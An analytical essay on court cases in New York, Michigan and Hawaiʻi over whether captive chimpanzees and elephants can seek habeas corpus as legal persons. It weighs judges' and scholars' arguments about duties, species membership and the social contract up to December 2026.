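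NhRP's new affidavits were meant to show that chimpanzees can bear duties. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard constitutional scholar who supported NhRP, added that medieval and early modern courts had tried animals for attacking people and eating crops. Webber replied that none of those trials took place in modern times or in New York. The judges were right that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, because the customs of a chimpanzee group are not duties under New York law. As Cupp pointed out, one could say that ants have a sense of responsibility to their colony, and surely no prosecutor thought of charging the chimpanzee that killed an infant chimpanzee at the Los Angeles Zoo in 2012.

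The definition of a person is much weaker. Peters took it from Black's Law Dictionary, which misquoted Salmond's "rights or duties" as "rights and duties". Wise writes that NhRP found the mistake by checking the edition the dictionary cited. The dictionary's editor promised a correction, but the First Department refused to consider it. Peters also cited the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who called a person "a subject of legal rights and duties". But Wise quotes a sentence from the same page in which Gray wrote that someone with rights but no duties is also a person. The misquotation and Gray's sentence remove much of the authority for requiring duties, though they don't make a chimpanzee a person.

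Wise also argued from the work of Wesley Hohfeld, who classified legal rights a century ago by what each one implies for other people. In Hohfeld's terms, bodily liberty is an immunity, which means that others lack the power to take it away. The holder need not be able to do anything in return. Cupp answered that Hohfeld was describing relations between human beings, so his work cannot determine who counts as a person. That is a fair reply to the claim that Hohfeld proves the case for chimpanzees, but it does not justify the definition, because even the rights that do involve duties place them on somebody else, as a baby's right to be fed places a duty on its parents.

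Infants and comatose adults are a problem for the duties argument. Neither can bear duties, yet both have rights, and New York courts have heard habeas corpus petitions on behalf of children. Peters wrote in a footnote that some people are less able to bear duties than others, but "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility". Webber answered that infants and comatose people are "still human beings, members of the human community".

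Both answers abandon the original test. A newborn now passes because of what other human beings can do, so the judge is asking whether the newborn belongs to the right group. That may be a sensible question, but the judge then has to explain why the right group is the human species, and neither Peters nor Webber did so at any length.

The example of companies seems to support the judges' view that legal persons must have duties, since a company can owe taxes and lose lawsuits. Webber also noted that courts gave companies rights to protect the people who own them. This is a good reason not to treat companies as a precedent for apes, but it doesn't show that every person must have duties. Both departments cited cases in which companies had failed to get habeas corpus as evidence that the remedy is only for humans. In one of those cases, according to NhRP's notes, the judges had reasoned that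 nobody can lock up a company. That reasoning doesn't apply to chimpanzees, which can be locked up.

### Cupp's defence of the human community

The judges had not explained why the law counts people with severe cognitive disabilities as persons without measuring what each of them can do. Cupp, two of whose articles Peters had relied on, did so in a 2016 brief. He argued that humans are the only creatures we know of that are normally capable of living under a system of legal rights and responsibilities. No chimpanzee, however clever, ever reaches that norm, he argued, whereas people with severe cognitive disabilities belong to the species that sets it. They are also other people's parents, children and spouses, and anyone may become disabled.

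He also thought that personhood for intelligent animals would endanger disabled people. If courts connect personhood with intelligence, he wrote, society may gradually come to see the least intelligent humans "more like we now view animals". He quoted Tribe, who had written in 2001, while praising Wise's work, that if infants and people with advanced Alzheimer's have rights only when others choose to grant them, the possibilities are "genocidal and horrific".

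Wise had replied that autonomy is enough for rights but not required for them, so a person who lacks it loses no rights. That is a complete answer logically, but Cupp was worried about how people's thinking would change over many years, which logic can't settle. Still, he gave no example of a court reducing a disabled person's rights after protecting an animal. The duties test carries the same risk because it also judges a being by its abilities, and Peters needed a footnote to protect disabled people's rights from it.

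Cupp asked NhRP why a permanently comatose infant has rights, if not because it is human. NhRP's equality argument depends on the answer. If the infant has rights because it belongs to the human community, Tommy's case is different, and a court can fairly treat the two differently. The example of infants therefore disproves the rule that every person must be able to bear duties, but it doesn't establish that a chimpanzee has a right to liberty. NhRP still needed its argument from autonomy for that.

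### The philosophers' reply

Seventeen philosophers supported NhRP in the Court of Appeals with *Proposed Brief by Amici Curiae Philosophers in Support of the Petitioner-Appellant* (Andrews, Comstock and colleagues, 2018). They argued that a species is only one level of biological classification, so a judge who relies on it must explain why the law should draw the line there and not at the genus, which includes Neanderthals, or the family, which includes chimpanzees. Species change gradually and their members vary, so no set of traits is shared by all human beings and no other species. If human beings matter because of abilities they usually have, being human is just a rough sign of those abilities, and a court should look for the abilities themselves.

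The philosophers also corrected Peters on the social contract, which she had described as an exchange of rights for responsibilities. In Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, persons exist and have rights before the contract, and they become citizens by agreeing to it. Their reading is right, and habeas corpus has never been limited to parties to such a contract. Wise gives the example of the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, whom the US Supreme Court allowed to seek it. But Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau were writing about human beings, so a court cannot determine from their work whether apes have natural rights.

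Andrews and colleagues made a less convincing argument about community. They argued that Tommy and Kiko already belonged to the human community because people had brought them into it and the chimpanzees depended on their keepers for food, water and shelter. The same is true of dogs and farm pigs. The philosophers accepted that any sentient animal in such relationships could qualify, but NhRP was asking the court for something much narrower.

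The species argument does not fully answer Cupp either. He drew the line at humans because they normally make and live under law, not because he thought human DNA produces rights, and that is the kind of reason the philosophers said was missing. It explains well why every human being is included, but it is much less clear why it should exclude everyone else, since the ability to take part in a legal system has little to do with how badly a being suffers from confinement.

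### Fahey's concurrence

On 8 May 2018 the Court of Appeals again refused leave to appeal. It gave no reason, as NhRP acknowledged in its press statement, Choplin (2018), *New York judge condemns rightlessness of chimpanzees*. The court grants only about one such request in twenty. But in a concurrence, *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Fahey (2018) stressed that the refusal did not decide whether NhRP was right.

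Judge Fahey first addressed the argument that chimpanzees cannot have rights because they cannot bear duties. Following the philosopher Tom Regan, he distinguished a moral agent, who can freely choose to act as morality requires, from a moral patient, who can be wronged. An infant is only a moral patient, yet nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for one. So even if chimpanzees cannot bear duties, that does not decide whether they can have rights.

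Without the argument about duties, Fahey wrote, the First Department's conclusion rested on "nothing more than" the premise that a chimpanzee is not human. This is fair to Webber, who gave no reason for drawing the line at the human community, but less fair to the position Cupp had defended, which Fahey did not discuss. Fahey agreed that every human being has intrinsic dignity, but added that elevating our own species should not mean lowering other highly intelligent ones.

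Fahey proposed that courts ask of a chimpanzee "whether he or she has the right to liberty protected by habeas corpus", instead of whether the animal fits the definition of a person. He thought the answer should depend on the nature of chimpanzees as a species. He relied on the primatologists' affidavits and also cited the ethicist Tom Beauchamp and the psychologist Victoria Wobber. Beauchamp and Wobber hold that an action is autonomous if it is intentional, adequately informed and free of controlling influences, and that chimpanzees can act this way.

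This approach has the advantage of letting a judge consider one right at a time. Courts can't avoid the word "person", because the New York statute gives habeas corpus to a "person" illegally imprisoned. But the statute doesn't define the word, and Peters herself had looked to the common law for its meaning, so a court could call a chimpanzee a person for this purpose alone. A more serious problem is that Fahey never explained which abilities give rise to a right to liberty, or how much of them an animal needs. He ended by saying that a chimpanzee may arguably not be a person but is certainly "not merely a thing". He didn't say that chimpanzees have a right to liberty, only that courts should consider the question.

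### The objection to transfers

Fahey also thought that the First Department had misread *Dawson*, the case it relied on to reject a transfer to a sanctuary. The prisoner in that 1986 case wanted to leave a special housing unit but would have stayed in the same prison, and the Court of Appeals held that he could not use habeas corpus for that. It contrasted his situation with a 1961 case in which a prisoner had properly used habeas corpus to challenge his transfer from prison to an institution for the insane. Fahey concluded that habeas corpus can be used to seek a move to a separate institution of a different kind, such as a sanctuary.

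Webber had described both cases accurately, but she was wrong to think that the chimpanzees were in the same position as Dawson. Save the Chimps, the Florida sanctuary that had offered them places, housed 248 chimpanzees on twelve three-acre islands, according to Andrews and colleagues. Moving there would have been very different from moving to another part of Lavery's warehouse.

Even so, neither prisoner is a close parallel, because both were serving lawful sentences and Tommy and Kiko were not. NhRP's notes on the ruling give better examples. New York courts have used habeas corpus to transfer children and incapacitated adults from one custodian to another. These children and adults also needed someone to look after them, but the courts did not treat that as a reason to deny them habeas corpus.

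### The limits of the opinion and the fate of the chimpanzees

Fahey had voted to refuse leave in 2015, when the petitions were new. In 2018 he wrote that he had "struggled" with that decision and still questioned it. He said that if the court heard the new appeal, he would most likely vote to affirm because the petitions were now repeated ones. Wise therefore goes too far in writing that Fahey found the First Department's case wrongly decided. Fahey rejected its reasoning about persons and transfers but would probably have left its result in place. None of the other four judges joined his opinion, and as a concurrence it did not bind later courts.

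No court ordered the release of any of the four chimpanzees. In 2015, Stony Brook returned Hercules and Leo to the Louisiana research centre that owned them. They reached a sanctuary in Georgia in 2018, after the centre decided to retire its chimpanzees. Tommy went to a zoo in Michigan, where he later died. After the ruling in May 2018, Choplin wrote that NhRP would keep trying to move Kiko to Save the Chimps.

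## Have later courts accepted Judge Fahey's reasoning?

No American court has adopted Judge Fahey's reasoning. New York's highest court rejected it in 2022, in the case of an elephant called Happy, and Michigan's courts rejected a case brought on behalf of seven chimpanzees without discussing his reasoning. Three judges have taken positions close to Fahey's, all in dissent.

### Happy's case

In 2018, NhRP petitioned for Happy, who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for decades. This time the Court of Appeals agreed to hear the case. Fahey (2026) disclosed in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* that he had voted to hear it, but he reached the retirement age of 70 before the argument. In June 2022 the court ruled against Happy by five votes to two, as Dhanis and Nerozzi (2022) reported for Fox News.

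animallaw.info's *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* reproduces the majority opinion by Chief Judge Janet DiFiore. She held that habeas corpus protects people's liberty "because they are humans", and that an animal's autonomy or intelligence does not determine whether the remedy is available. Fahey had wanted judges to examine those very qualities.

DiFiore relied less on duties than the earlier New York judges had. She wrote only that personhood is "often connected with the capacity" to bear them, and repeated that humans have this capacity as a species. Her main ground, stated openly, was that the animal is not human, which is the reasoning Fahey had criticised in 2018. She added in support that New York law had never treated animals as persons with a right to liberty. That was true, but NhRP was asking the court to change the law.

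DiFiore also rejected Fahey's view of transfers. She wrote that a transfer to a sanctuary would only move Happy from one lawful confinement to another, and that by requesting a transfer, NhRP had implicitly conceded that Happy had no right to be at liberty. NhRP accepted that the zoo complied with every animal-care law but argued that the common law still made the confinement unlawful. DiFiore therefore assumed the answer to the disputed question when she called the confinement lawful.

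Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented, both basing their arguments on Happy's autonomy, according to the New York Law Journal's *New York Court of Appeals Roundup* (2022). Wilson would have recognised Happy's "right to petition for her liberty", partly because "the rights we confer on others define who we are as a society", as quoted in The New Leaf Journal's *Pachyderm Habeas and Dissents*. Rivera called the confinement "inherently harmful". Both went further than Fahey, who had said he would probably have voted against Tommy and Kiko on procedural grounds.

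They also supported his argument with history, noting that courts had used habeas corpus to help enslaved people and abused women and children before the rest of the law properly recognised their rights. The dissenters saw helping an autonomous animal as the next step. DiFiore accepted the history but called the step "an odious comparison with concerning implications". Her better objection was that the dissenters had identified no legal source for an animal's right to liberty. Fahey had not identified one in 2018 either.

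### The Michigan Court of Appeals

In 2023 NhRP filed a complaint for seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It alleged that the zoo kept them indoors all winter, and that one of them, Louie, had lived alone for at least half his life and had posed for photographs with visitors while chained to a leash. The trial judge refused the complaint without a hearing, on the ground that chimpanzees are not persons. NhRP appealed, and three judges heard the argument on 14 October 2025 and ruled three days later, according to CBS News.

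In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Ackerman (2025), writing for all three judges, ruled for NhRP on two small procedural points. If a Michigan trial judge refuses habeas corpus, the applicant may appeal without first asking permission. NhRP, though a corporation, also counts as a "person" who may sue on a prisoner's behalf. But the prisoner must also be a person, one with an interest in personal liberty.

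Neither the state constitution nor the habeas corpus statute defines that kind of person. Ackerman therefore turned to the English common law, which remains in force in Michigan until it expires or is changed. He relied mainly on William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who divided persons into natural ones, "such as the God of nature formed us", and artificial ones such as corporations. Blackstone described natural liberty as God's gift to man. He defined property as "sole and despotic dominion" over external things, and traced it to the passage in Genesis where God gives man dominion over every living thing. Ackerman found the same treatment of animals in old English and American cases. The two from Michigan were *Sterling* (1888), about the right to take wild animals for food, and *Ten Hopen* (1893), about the ownership of dogs. He concluded that captured chimpanzees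 are property and not persons.

NhRP had compared the chimpanzees with enslaved people and with women, for whom courts had granted habeas corpus. Ackerman answered that both were always persons. He wrote that the atrocity of slavery was that the law allowed owners to treat persons as property, and that even the clause of the US Constitution that counted three-fifths of the enslaved population called them "Persons". This is a strong answer to the analogy, because no court that freed a slave had to extend personhood beyond the human species. But it also weakens his own argument, because if the law once treated the same people as both persons and property, a chimpanzee's status as property does not prove that it is not a person, and Ackerman needed a separate reason to exclude chimpanzees.

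He offered one when he considered whether the common law should change. He wrote that only the Michigan Supreme Court could make so large a change, but he would have refused it anyway. Blackstone had explained habeas corpus by the king's right to know why anyone was holding one of his subjects. In Michigan, Ackerman reasoned, the people have replaced the king, and animals do not belong to that political community. Like Peters in Tommy's case, he then relied on the social contract, in which people exchange some of their natural freedom for the benefits of society. He quoted the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that people cannot make covenants with animals because animals do not understand our speech. Ackerman considered the capacity to make this exchange a central part of being a person, and chimpanzees lack it.

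### Justice Welch's dissent

On 17 July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court refused leave to appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, writing in one unsigned sentence that it was "not persuaded that the questions presented should be reviewed by this Court". Elizabeth Welch, one of its seven justices, wrote the only dissent, published with the order.

Welch doubted that an eighteenth-century jurist's interpretation of Genesis was a sound basis for Michigan law today. She said that Blackstone had added the word "despotic", which does not appear in Genesis 1, and that many theologians understand "dominion" as care for creation. She also noted that the US government had used the same idea to justify conquering Native American nations. Her theological point does little to weaken the ruling, because Ackerman had cited Blackstone as evidence of how the common law classified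 animals, and Blackstone could have misread Genesis but still described English law correctly. Her doubt about relying on so old a view matters more, because it concerns whether the classification should last.

Her answer to the Michigan cases is more effective. *Sterling* and *Ten Hopen* concerned how people come to own animals. Neither involved habeas corpus, and neither court considered whether an owned animal could benefit from it. Ackerman was therefore wrong to treat them as settling the matter, though no Michigan case supported NhRP either.

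Welch answered the social contract argument by citing a brief by the philosophers Gary Comstock, Peter Singer and Adam Lerner. Like the philosophers in Tommy's case, they argued that for Locke and Rousseau natural rights come before the contract. Ackerman's own quotations from Blackstone support Welch on this point. Blackstone called natural liberty "a right inherent in us by birth", and a man who gives up part of his liberty on entering society must already have it, so the contract cannot be its source. But this doesn't show that chimpanzees have natural liberty, because Blackstone reserved it for beings who can tell good from evil.

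Welch's last argument, which resembled Fahey's about infants, was that people too young or too ill to agree to a contract are still persons. The zoo's lawyers, Churchill and White (2026), replied in *Defendants-Appellees’ Response to Plaintiff-Appellant’s Motion for Reconsideration* that the law protects such people through guardians, lawyers and the insanity defence without denying that they are persons. That is true, but it supports Welch, because it means that personhood in Michigan does not depend on the capacity to enter a contract.

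The zoo had a better argument about representation. People have long experience of understanding what other people want, but nobody can reliably say what a chimpanzee wants from a lawsuit, so an organisation could use the animal to pursue its own goals. NhRP had no relationship with the seven chimpanzees and did not name several of them in its complaint. A judge could guard against this by taking independent advice, as the Buenos Aires court did for Sandra.

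Welch wanted the court to hear the case and consider whether the scientific evidence should change the law. Like Fahey, she did not conclude that chimpanzees have a right to liberty. She did not cite Fahey's opinion, but quoted Judge Jaffe's 2015 ruling. She called the evidence "seemingly undisputed", but the case ended without a hearing at which it could be disputed. Her most vivid example is a single anecdote about an animal at another institution, a laboratory chimpanzee named Bruno who signed "key" and "out" when a researcher asked his name.

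### The zoo's argument that the apes can never be free

On 6 August, Mikita, Davis and Stein (2026) argued in *Plaintiff-Appellant's Motion for Reconsideration* that the court had a duty to correct outdated common law. They cited its 1960 decision in *Montgomery*, in which the court rejected Blackstone's view of marriage and gave wives the same right as husbands to claim damages for the loss of a spouse's companionship. They had to show a "palpable error", which is difficult when the court has given almost no reasons. The motion appears to have still been undecided in early December 2026.

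Churchill and White opposed it on 24 August. "The one thing that these chimpanzees will never be is free," they wrote. The animals were born in captivity and could not survive in the wild, so a court could not restore a liberty they had never had and could only move them to another place of confinement, probably in a state that would again treat them as property.

The claim that nobody can restore a liberty the chimpanzees never had would also rule out habeas corpus for a person born into slavery. Habeas corpus tests whether the present detention is lawful. The lawyers are right that a sanctuary is still confinement, and DiFiore had refused Happy partly for that reason. But the objection is weaker under Michigan's statute, which, as Ackerman noted, counts a child whose custody is in dispute as a "prisoner" and lets the judge commit a prisoner to whatever custodian the judge considers proper.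 A Michigan court can therefore use habeas corpus to move someone who will still need a keeper, and Ackerman did not rely on the transfer in refusing the chimpanzees. Still, it would be strange if the right ended when the animals crossed the state border.

### Where would the line fall?

Ackerman objected that an exception for intelligent animals has "no natural stopping point". He quoted the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's observation that even a dog knows the difference between being stumbled over and being kicked. If a court frees chimpanzees because of their minds, it will have to consider elephants, then dogs, and perhaps farmed pigs.

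Holmes's dog is a poor example, because telling an accident from an attack requires much less than planning for the future. But the objection is a strong one against NhRP's own evidence. In Happy's case, its experts called elephants autonomous because an internal cognitive process, rather than reflex alone, directs their behaviour. Dogs, pigs and many birds would probably pass that test.

A court could answer the objection with a stricter test that fits the harm, such as requiring proof that the animal can suffer from the prospect of endless confinement, as one of the scientists in Kiko's case said chimpanzees can. That test would exclude many animals whose behaviour is more than reflex. Common-law judges often decide a clear case before they know where the boundary lies, and they can rule on a chimpanzee without settling the status of pigs. Limiting the right to liberty to humans would draw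 a much clearer boundary, but clarity alone doesn't justify denying liberty to every other animal. The objection is therefore a good reason for judges to demand a precise test before they free an ape, and neither Fahey nor Welch supplied one.

### Should judges or legislators decide?

The New York majority thought any change should come from the legislature. Lawmakers can decide the status of zoos, farms and laboratories together, set deadlines, and fund sanctuaries, while a judge hears a case about one animal or one zoo. Lawmakers can also ban the private keeping of chimpanzees without deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person.

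NhRP replies that judges made the common law and so are responsible for keeping it up to date. The history of habeas corpus helps this argument. DiFiore wrote that the legislature cannot abolish the remedy or make it less effective, and Ackerman wrote that no statute can narrow what the Michigan constitution guarantees. Judges therefore cannot avoid deciding what the word "person" means in a habeas corpus case. But a decision like *Montgomery* is a limited precedent for NhRP, because that court removed an unfair difference between husbands and wives, who were already persons, and the change did not raise the question of which other beings might be recognized as persons next.

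The objection is stronger against a ruling that makes animals persons generally, which would affect people and industries that no judge had heard from, than against a decision that one species may seek one right. Even so, a statute is still a more practical way to help all captive chimpanzees. Welch ended her dissent by reminding the legislature that it could reconsider the law on keeping them.

Michigan's Court of Appeals deferred to the state Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case. Ackerman's published opinion therefore binds the state's trial judges until the Supreme Court or the legislature acts.

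### The position in December 2026

The Colorado Supreme Court refused habeas corpus for elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo in January 2025. In his Michigan ruling, Ackerman quotes that court's observation that no court in the United States had ever recognised the legal personhood of a nonhuman species. Mikita and colleagues report that Hawaiʻi's intermediate appeal court relied on Ackerman's ruling in January 2026 when it ruled against Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, and that opponents of a similar case in Pennsylvania have cited it too.

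Hawaiʻi's Supreme Court agreed in June to hear the elephants' case, and Fahey filed his brief in October. He goes further than he did in 2018, arguing that habeas corpus "should turn on the intrinsic nature of the being seeking relief", particularly its autonomy and capacity for self-determination, and that elephants have both. He writes that a court should at least hear their claims on the merits. The brief supports one side, and it has no more legal authority than any other brief.

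The justices heard the case on 9 November 2026 in a school theatre, in front of about 500 pupils. *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026) reports that NhRP's lawyer, Jake Davis, asked them to declare Mari and Vaigai eligible for a hearing on whether they can go free. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.
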